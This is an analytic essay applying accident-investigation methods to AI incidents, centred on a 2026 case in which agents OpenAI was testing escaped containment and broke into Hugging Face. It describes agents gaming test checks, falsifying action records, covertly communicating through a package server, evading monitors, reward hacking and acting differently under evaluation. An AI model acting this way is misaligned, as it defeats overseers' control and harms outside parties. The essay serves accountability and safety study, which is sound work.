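Better tracing would not solve the whole problem, because identifiable companies often give no proper account of what happened. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as containing a response. Only five of the 163 reports were official responses from the developer or deployer. Most of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had done, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

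Those answers often shifted the blame along the supply chain. After critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, a spokesperson for its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said customers could tailor the algorithm to their own practice.

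Incident data support the claim that identifying a responsible party does not guarantee accountability. Cases where a single organisation both developed and deployed the system, and so had nobody else to blame, made up about 45% of all the incidents but only 33% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues see some evidence here that a known responsible party makes a response less likely, but the numbers are too small to support that. Only 16 of the 48 incidents with a response were of this kind, and a proportionate share would have been about 22. The database also relies on news coverage and on a few prolific contributors, and most of the tagged responses did not come from the responsible companies.

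In seven of the incidents that drew a response, an organisation had harmed users of a system it had both developed and deployed. In three of these, public authorities used existing trade or data-protection law to hold the company to account. The other companies mostly offered little, such as an acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that having a forum with legal powers matters more for getting companies to respond than knowing whom to blame.

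### Adding duties to the map

Given this objection, a causal map alone cannot establish who is accountable, but an analyst might be able to add what the map lacks. Porter and colleagues start with causes and then add each actor's role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties of its role before anything went wrong.

They also propose that an assigned duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The clerk's duty in the charger case was unachievable. An engineer who must both meet a launch date and ensure the product is safe may have conflicting duties.

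In an invented accident at sea, an operator on shore sees that a crewless cargo ship is about to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before she can change its course. The ship's AI takes over, but it cannot identify the other vessel in time because salt has covered the cameras. The ships collide, and several sailors die. The operator's failure to steer contributed to the collision, but she had no way to steer once the connection failed. Porter and colleagues ask instead whether she could have raised an alarm, whether the owner could have kept the cameras clean, and whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the problem.

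Ryan and colleagues turn this approach into a diagram that links actors to their tasks, duties and information. Analysts check each task against a list of prompts, including "missing", "overloaded", "misassigned" and "late". When the researchers applied the method to the Tempe crash, they recorded duty, causal contribution and liability separately. The emergency services and the safety driver both had legal duties, but of the two only the driver contributed to the crash. Uber's safety failings also contributed, but Ryan and colleagues knew of no specific legal duty that covered them, only established good practice at most.

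The method still depends on what outsiders can find out. Public documents did not name the people at Uber who made these decisions, so the diagram treats the company as a single actor and does not show what each person contributed. Ryan and colleagues also admit that judgements about moral accountability may be highly subjective.

### A rule for getting from causes to accountability

Reed and colleagues similarly want to allocate responsibility in supply chains according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Cobbe and colleagues describe a comparable approach to personal data by the EU's highest court, which has held that several organisations can be responsible for the same chain of processing, but typically only for the parts each one influences.

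These ideas suggest a bridging rule, which takes an investigator from a causal map to the actors who should answer. A forum can properly hold an actor to account for a contributing factor when four conditions are met:

1. The actor contributed, by doing something or failing to do it.
2. It already had a duty that covered this conduct, from a law, a contract, a professional standard or a company policy.
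3. It had the information and authority it needed to meet that duty.
4. The forum can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

The third condition guards against crumple zones. Without it, the rule would single out the pilot in command after almost any crash, because the regulations give the pilot the duty. But the condition creates a loophole, since a company could escape accountability by making sure it never learned about problems. An investigator should therefore treat a decision that left somebody uninformed or powerless as a separate contributing factor, and apply the four conditions to whoever made it.

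Unlike the law, the rule would not make an employer answer for an employee's negligence unless the employer had also contributed, for instance through poor supervision.

As a short test, suppose Shapira and colleagues' deleted-secret case happens in a small firm, where an employee owns the agent and a stranger makes the request.

| Candidate | Contribution | Prior duty | Power to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
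| Stranger | Asked the agent to delete the secret | Probably, under laws against interfering with computers | Yes |
| Agent | Disabled the email client | None, because an AI system cannot have one | Does not apply |
| Employee | Gave the agent unrestricted access | Only if the firm has a policy on access | Yes |
| Developers of the agent software | Made software that can run with such access | Unclear, especially if the licence disclaims liability | Partial: they can set safer defaults |
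| Model provider | Trained a model that gave in to the request | Depends on local law and the contract | Partial: current models cannot reliably tell who is giving an instruction |

The agent does not meet the conditions for accountability. Whether the employee does depends on the firm's policy. If it forbade unrestricted access, the employee has to answer to a manager. If there was no policy, the manager may instead have to answer to clients for the lost email. The stranger meets the first three conditions, but no forum can act until somebody identifies the stranger.

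The table also corrects a point in the original account. When Shapira and colleagues list the candidates, they suggest that the software's developers gave the agent unrestricted access, but their own description of the experiment includes this access among the research team's choices. Asking who had the power to prevent each contribution reveals details like this.

The model provider is the hardest candidate to judge. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model handles instructions and ordinary data the same way, so better engineering alone may not stop it from obeying the wrong person. If that is right, the provider could have warned its customers about the weakness even though it could not have removed it. Whether it had a duty to warn them depends on what it knew about its model's behavior.

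## The objection that misaligned AI breaks the models' assumptions

The AI model in the deleted-secret case followed the wrong person's instructions. A model that pursues an aim nobody gave it and works around obstacles is a harder case. Safety scientists developed layered accident models for ferries, reactors and aircraft, which don't pursue aims of their own. Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis suits systems that do not learn, behave mostly predictably, and have objectives that engineers programmed explicitly. A critic can argue that misaligned AI breaks five assumptions behind these methods, so an investigator could draw a clear map of an AI incident and still question the wrong people.

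### Equipment has no aims

In Rasmussen and Svedung's example, a truck spilled oil that ran downhill toward a stream. The oil had no goal of reaching the stream, so it would not have sought another route if a wall had blocked it. Only the people on their map had purposes, so Rasmussen and Svedung could safely put the equipment on the lowest level with the boulder.

When a safeguard blocks an AI agent, the agent may look for another way to reach its goal, which makes causes harder to judge. A contributing factor is something without which the accident would have been less likely, and the missing approval step in the charger case seems to qualify. But if the retailer had required approval for closing safety complaints, an agent that training had rewarded for closures might have started relabelling them as delivery problems, which it could close by itself. The approval step would then have changed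 how the fire came about without making it much less likely. On an AcciMap, every gap the agent used looks like a cause, even if fixing any one gap would have made little difference.

Rasmussen warned that removing a root cause probably only postpones an accident. His warning applies more strongly to misaligned AI, because an agent might find another route to the accident within minutes.

In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reports that Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, objected to the language of a popular account that called groups of AI agents "civilizations", but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. An investigator can accept Seth's objection and still record whether an agent kept trying for the same result after something blocked it.

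Accident investigators have also dealt with deliberate behaviour at the sharp end. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators still found contributing factors at higher levels, such as German rules that did not make clear when a doctor should put public safety ahead of a patient's confidentiality.

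HFACS handles sabotage less well because it defines violations as deliberate rule-breaking without intent to cause harm. That definition may fit a misaligned agent better than a saboteur. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task behaves much like a worker who props open a fire door to save time, although a manager can discipline the worker but not the agent.

### Barriers fail by chance

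In the Swiss cheese model, the holes, or weaknesses in each barrier, line up at random. Kroll and colleagues add that analysts should generally assume the people running a system are trying in good faith to avoid failure. An AI agent that searches its barriers for weaknesses doesn't fit either assumption.

Suppose three independent barriers each let a hazard through one time in ten. A hazard that arrives at random gets past all three one time in a thousand. An agent that can try the barriers one by one and keep its progress needs an average of ten attempts at each, or thirty in all. A manager who relied on the one-in-a-thousand figure would badly underestimate the risk from such an agent.

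The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has studied how well models get past barriers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not read their reasoning.

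According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment therefore shows what models can do when researchers ask them to escape, but it is weak evidence of how often they would try unprompted.

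Security engineers have always had to assume that an opponent is looking for weaknesses, so accident analysts can borrow from them. Barrett and colleagues point out that STAMP works for security losses as well as for accidents. An analyst can keep the same control diagram and ask how something inside each barrier could get out, as well as how the barrier might break. The direction a threat comes from matters because a barrier against outsiders can help someone inside. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to stop hijackers, and the Germanwings co-pilot used one to keep the captain out.

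Asking this question also changes what a company has to explain. A deployer that left a password where only a determined searcher would find it might once have called this harmless. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it had strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model, whether from misuse or misalignment. For internal work, it added stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does and writes, and an alignment test that can block internal use. A lab that has planned for an agent that searches for weaknesses can hardly claim later that such behavior was unforeseeable.

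### Somebody designed the behaviour

After the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an investigator could find the gap in the software requirements and ask who was responsible for the document. Nobody writes down a trained model's aims in this way. Engineers choose rewards and data, and training produces tendencies they may not have wanted or expected. An investigator might find every decision they made and still not know which produced the behaviour. Even OpenAI could say only that several changes to GPT-4o had probably combined to make it sycophantic.

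Misbehaviour can also develop after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. If an agent could not complete the task as specified, it was supposed to stop and explain why.

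When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether an automated check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence telling the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

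Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

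The HFACS category of organisational climate includes unwritten beliefs about what an organisation really rewards, which staff pick up by seeing who gets promoted. Vaid's agents were in a similar position, because they had a written rule against cheating and a record showing that cheats passed. Vaid interprets the acceptance label as a group norm, but allows that the record may also have helped agents cheat by showing them a method that worked.

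The comparison needs some caution because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The habit also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

A climate among agents is, though, easier to investigate in one respect than a climate among people, because much of it consists of text in a file and the output of an automated check. Nobody told the agents to cheat, but somebody wrote the sentence about acceptance, and somebody chose a check that the agents could pass by cheating. Investigators can ask those people what they knew about the risk.

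### The record shows what happened

An AI model may behave differently during a test without anybody having arranged it. Investigators trust an aircraft's flight recorder after a crash because neither the aircraft nor the recorder works differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, because their software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. But engineers had written that software on purpose, so prosecutors could look for the people who ordered it.

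In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal activity as well as its words to see whether it also acted on such suspicions. cheema (2026), a user of the web forum LessWrong, reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, which leaves outsiders unsure how far to discount the audit.

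The reasoning that models write down as they work is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this will continue as models become more capable. Better initial training and some changes in architecture help models reason without writing the steps down, and later training can improve their control over what they write.

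An earlier AISI study shows why it would matter if investigators lost access to a model's private reasoning. Researchers gave models a history that already included reasoning about sabotage. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview carried on with it, what it presented to users did not match its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models. The researchers found this mismatch by reading the reasoning.

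Investigators are used to witnesses who may be lying, so they usually look for records that the witness could not alter. An agent's written reasoning is useful testimony too, but an investigator should check it against something independent, such as network logs on another company's servers. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own run records, according to 凤凰网科技, although the testing group METR found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in altering their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.

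Worse records could weaken accountability even where the duties are clear. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. Under the bridging rule, an actor needs the information to meet its duty, so a lab's leaders could defend a release by pointing to clean test results. That defence is poor if they already knew that the model often suspected it was being tested. They also had public warnings such as *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which used 25 expert interviews, among other evidence, to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations of AI might become harder. A lab's decision to release a model it cannot properly monitor belongs on the map.

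### Each actor sits on one level

An AcciMap puts equipment, staff and managers on separate levels, but AI now does work that belongs on several of them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people use AI to accelerate AI research. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically have one frontier agent monitor another. The same model could help write a lab's training code, carry out a customer's task and check the result.

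Suppose the lab in the charger case uses a copy of its model to read a sample of the closed complaints. If the copy also treats a closed complaint as a solved one, it will approve the sample, and two defences will fail for the same reason. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure and guard against it with safety systems of different designs.

An AI model can be strict when reviewing copies of itself. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats by agents running the same model. It is much less certain that a copy would do as well with a subtler fault, which it might not recognise as a fault.

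STAMP handles this better than AcciMap or HFACS because each box on a control diagram represents a job. Barrett and colleagues observe that an AI system can be both a controller and something that others control, so the analyst can draw the same model twice, once in each role. A manager who answers to a director and supervises a team also holds both roles, but she knows who appointed her to each, and the analyst can ask her. With an AI model, the analyst has to find the person who gave it the second job.

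### The reply that people made the choices

Most of these answers lead back to human decisions, and some writers think this refutes the objection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the basic argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They wrote that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email can be an ordinary message with a link, and the model that writes the message is never shown the malicious page behind the link.

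They also saw why companies might prefer to treat safety as a property of the model, since a company would then be liable only when its safety guarantees failed. They wanted outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that finds one it cannot prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model despite knowing the danger. The bridging rule has to close the same loophole, in which an actor benefits from not finding out.

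Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, extend the argument to the 2026 cases in which agents broke into outside systems. They write that company decision-makers set the agents' goals and limits, and that whatever a model does results from human processes and decisions. They warn that an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour risks building the company's defence. They would begin with management's decisions and the agents' working environment.

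Narayanan and Kapoor are right that talk of rogue agents can distract an inquiry from the people who gave the agents access. But their argument was strongest for misuse, where a person supplies the bad aim, and they said that it applied "less strongly" to problems such as accidents and reward hacking. Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) presents their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

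Vaid's results support Cullen. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a similar experiment, three OpenAI models cheated in 58% to 96% of cases after a single accepted cheat. The teams in the two experiments had much the same setup, so the choice of model made a large difference. Training and selecting a model are still human decisions, but an investigator who ignored how the models behaved would not know whether to question the deployer about the shared record or the developer about the training.

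Engineers also cannot yet reliably predict what aims a reward will produce in a model. An engineer who picked a sensible reward and had no warning of trouble may have little to answer for under the bridging rule. An executive who approved the release knowing that the model's aims were uncertain may have more to answer for, provided that some duty covered the decision.

### Four places to put the model

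The model's position on the map affects whom an inquiry questions first. The table compares four positions, using the version of the charger case in which the lab uses a copy of the model to check closed complaints.

| Placement | What the investigator asks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Was the product suitable for the job, and did it have adequate safeguards? | The lab as its maker and the retailer as its user |
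| Sharp-end actor | What information did the agent have, what did it do, and which rules did it break? | The retailer's managers who set its task, and then the lab that trained it |
| Insider | What access did it have, who was watching, and could anyone stop it? | Mainly the retailer, much as an employer would |
| Component on several levels | Which jobs did the model have, and who assigned each one? | The retailer for the complaints work, and the lab for the checking and for any flaw the copies share |

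The table for the Tempe crash treated Uber's software as equipment. This helps because hardly anyone thinks an inquiry can end by blaming a machine. It also fits the Knight Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species. But investigators tend to expect harmful equipment to be faulty, and the charger agent was doing what its training had rewarded. They might also overlook that the agent could find a way around a new safeguard.

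Placing the agent at the sharp end, as Ezell and colleagues' scheme does, draws attention to its behaviour, but people may then blame the agent and lose interest in everyone else. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, participants blamed the AI considerably more than the user. An agent could become a moral crumple zone with almost no downside for a company, because no employee would have to take the blame.

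An investigator could also treat the model as an insider, like an employee with enough access to important systems to do serious damage, by mistake or on purpose. This approach accounts for the search for weaknesses and gives the deployer duties that a forum can check, such as limiting access and maintaining a working way to stop the agent mid-task.

The insider comparison is less helpful for understanding the developer's role. Employers do not usually get thousands of identical workers from one supplier that can change them all overnight. A deployer can restrict a model's access, but it cannot inspect the model's training or correct a flaw that every copy shares. Treating the model only as an insider would therefore put too much responsibility on the deployer, which would benefit companies that sell models.

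Drawing the AI model once for each of its jobs takes more work but gives the most complete answer. In the charger case, one copy would appear at the sharp end and the other among the lab's technical managers, where a person would otherwise have read the sample. The retailer's manager would have to explain why the agent could close complaints without approval. The lab's research team would have to explain why it trusted a copy of the model to check the model, and the lab's leaders would have to say whether they had asked anyone to test the arrangement. But adding boxes also gives everyone involved more people to blame, so the problem of many hands could get worse.

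To limit that danger, no chain of causes should end at a model, and every box containing a model should also name the person or organisation that gave it the job and the access it needed. An agent working alone on a single task then needs only one box at the sharp end, with the developer and deployer above it. If nobody at the company can supply a name, the investigator should record the missing assignment as a contributing factor at the level of the managers who should have made it.

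## Test on the OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The case is a hard test for layered accident models because it combines familiar management failures with behaviour nobody intended. Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. Nearly everything public about their decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

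### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes and meant to keep most of them apart from one another. Many had no direct internet access. The agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which it ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet.

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

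By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

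The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. On 5 July responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

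### The intrusion

The main test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass, an agent must use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not plan to release. The rest, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

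Agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July and built a new message board the same day. OpenAI later invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

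Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a second check would disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this check, for example by replacing the target programs with easier ones or falsifying the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

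OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have deterred agents that already had them.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials left exposed in a public dataset. On 11 July agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset processing and began running commands on its servers. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, agents had run code on 41 of its production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

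### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company could not say which model the system used, and had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work using this family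 of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

Nguyen and colleagues, who criticize talk of "rogue" agents, describe the incident as a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from 26 May to 29 July. The count is right, but it combines two delays. The intrusion began 46 days after the first observation, and by the last shutdown OpenAI had been blocking ExploitGym for more than a week. Their timeline also places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the 27 June alert, although Wijk and colleagues counted them on the board that agents built in July. Nobody has published the size of the June board, so these figures are not a sound basis for judging the on-call staff's advice.

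### An AcciMap of the intrusion

An AcciMap needs a critical event, and the best choice here is the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, after OpenAI repaired Artifactory. The table uses the levels of the AI hierarchy and adds dates. Its top row relies on a policy analysis, IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

| Level | Date | Contributing factor | What it led to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
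| Legislators | Throughout | Federal law did not require labs to report on internal models or incidents | OpenAI had no such duty to report the compromise of Artifactory | IAPS |
| Company leadership | Before July | OpenAI lacked clear rules on when to escalate misaligned behaviour and who could stop a run | Staff dealt with each warning separately | OpenAI |
| Company leadership | Before July | OpenAI did not extend its production safeguards to all internal tests | No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the test | OpenAI |
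| Technical management | By May | OpenAI gave agents in separate sandboxes one shared login | Agents could leave each other notes | OpenAI |
| Technical management | During training | Training rewarded some agents for getting round technical limits | This behaviour became more common | OpenAI |
| Technical management | 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests while the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board | Agents built another one within about a day | OpenAI |
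| Technical management | 7 July | The test included many tasks that were probably impossible | Agents looked for other ways to pass | Wijk and colleagues |
| Operating staff | Late May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access, but no shutdown followed | Agents continued to train with both available | OpenAI; Nguyen and colleagues |
| Operating staff | 27 June | On-call staff advised against stopping the test | Agents kept control of Artifactory until 5 July | OpenAI |
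| Model and tools | 8–13 July | Agents that OpenAI had launched pooled their discoveries and kept trying new routes | They reached Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| Model and tools | 8–9 July | JFrog's software had flaws that nobody had yet reported | Agents got past the network controls | OpenAI |
| Model and tools | 11 July | Hugging Face's dataset processing had flaws | Agents ran commands on its servers | Hugging Face |

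The two company-leadership factors come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report. OpenAI does not say who made these choices, so they might belong one level lower. The regulators' level is missing because none of these accounts supports a specific factor there. The legislators' factor is the weakest. A duty to report internal incidents might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask questions, but only two days passed between the discovery on 5 July and the resumption.

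The map is best at showing where information stopped. People at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. Rasmussen described this kind of break in the upward flow of information.

An AcciMap also links the continued training to the later containment failure, two causes that seem separate. The agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access were available. By letting training continue after the late May observation, OpenAI may have taught the model the behaviour that its staff then failed to contain.

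### The same facts in HFACS

HFACS starts from an unsafe act, and the case has several candidates. The next table uses the original categories.

| Fact | Category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Violation | Partial: many knew it was outside their task, but an AI system has no duty to obey a rule |
| On-call staff advised against stopping the test | Decision error | Good, though their reasons are not public |
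| The late May observation led to no shutdown | Failure to correct a known problem | Good, if a supervisor knew |
| Knowledge of the board did not reach the leaders on 5 July | Crew resource mismanagement | Good: the category covers poor communication between teams |
| OpenAI resumed the tests | Planned inappropriate operations | Partial: the leaders did not know about the board |
| The reasoning monitors did not cover the tests, and the rules for stopping a run were unclear | Operational process | Good |
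| Training rewarded agents for getting round limits | Operational process | Forced: the category can record a poor procedure but not what the model learned from it |
| JFrog's and Hugging Face's software had flaws | None | Needs the outside influences that the Australian version adds |

With HFACS, the investigator also asks whether a supervisor knew about the problem in late May, which the AcciMap leaves open. OpenAI's phrase "an internal team" does not show whether one did, so the investigator has to find out who managed the team and whether anyone told that person. If nobody did, communication failed, and someone other than the manager has to explain why.

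The violation category also fits these agents better than it fitted GPT-4o's flattery. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Although no manager had approved the attack, it resembled a routine violation because training had rewarded smaller breaches and nobody had stopped the earlier ones.

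Even so, the individual preconditions in HFACS explain no more about this intrusion than they did about GPT-4o. Poor teamwork does not fit either, because the agents cooperated when they should have worked alone.

### Do "training choices" explain the agents' behaviour?

Neither method explains why the agents kept working on impossible tasks, built a message board, or used means that nobody had given them. Training choices may explain this behaviour, but the evidence is stronger for some of it than for the rest.

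The evidence is strongest for persistence. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. These figures show which agents were most likely to go wrong, and they point to decisions that somebody could have made differently. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its targets could not be exploited in the intended way, so an inquiry could ask who knew this before the launch.

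It is plausible that training rewards led the model to use unauthorised means, but the evidence is less complete. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, but it has not published a comparison with a similar run without such rewards. The increase is consistent with rewards causing it, but a model might also find more openings because it is becoming more capable.

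The message board is the hardest part to explain. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool, and it believes agents extended this habit to channels it had not approved. But some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own reward would have had little reason to do so.

Shared training alone also cannot explain why agents made different choices. Some called the attack unethical and left. One told itself not to harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. As in Vaid's experiments, what agents saw others doing seems to have influenced their choices.

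The phrase "training choices" therefore explains only part of the behaviour. It also combines decisions that different people may have made: keeping broken tasks, rewarding results without checking the methods, training for persistence and collaboration, and continuing to train after late May. An investigator should give each decision its own box and name the person who made it. The decision to continue training is the easiest to question someone about, because it followed a warning.

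### Misalignment or ordinary failure?

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to both its models' behaviour and its own failures. It names four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also says that it failed to apply its production safeguards to internal tests and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed.

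In a separate Princeton report, Nguyen and colleagues examine the incident as a case of "AI model hazards" and reject the language of misalignment. They use the term for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards that companies can be held accountable for. They see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable.

OpenAI's experiments give them considerable support. When OpenAI tested models with the standing instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they are the best evidence of what a different decision would have changed. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because they would have interfered with the test, but that reason does not obviously apply to a monitor that reads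 the agents' reasoning and alerts a person.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to spot this behaviour. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June, investigated it and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses this problem more directly, because responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

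Nguyen and colleagues' reading works less well for 7 July. The responders had treated the compromise much like an ordinary security breach, closing the known route, removing the exposed login and rebuilding the server. That might have been enough if there had been only one bad flaw, but the agents would look for another, and they were online again within about a day of the tests resuming. To judge whether resuming was reasonable, an inquiry has to establish how the agents behaved and who at OpenAI understood that behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers also think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

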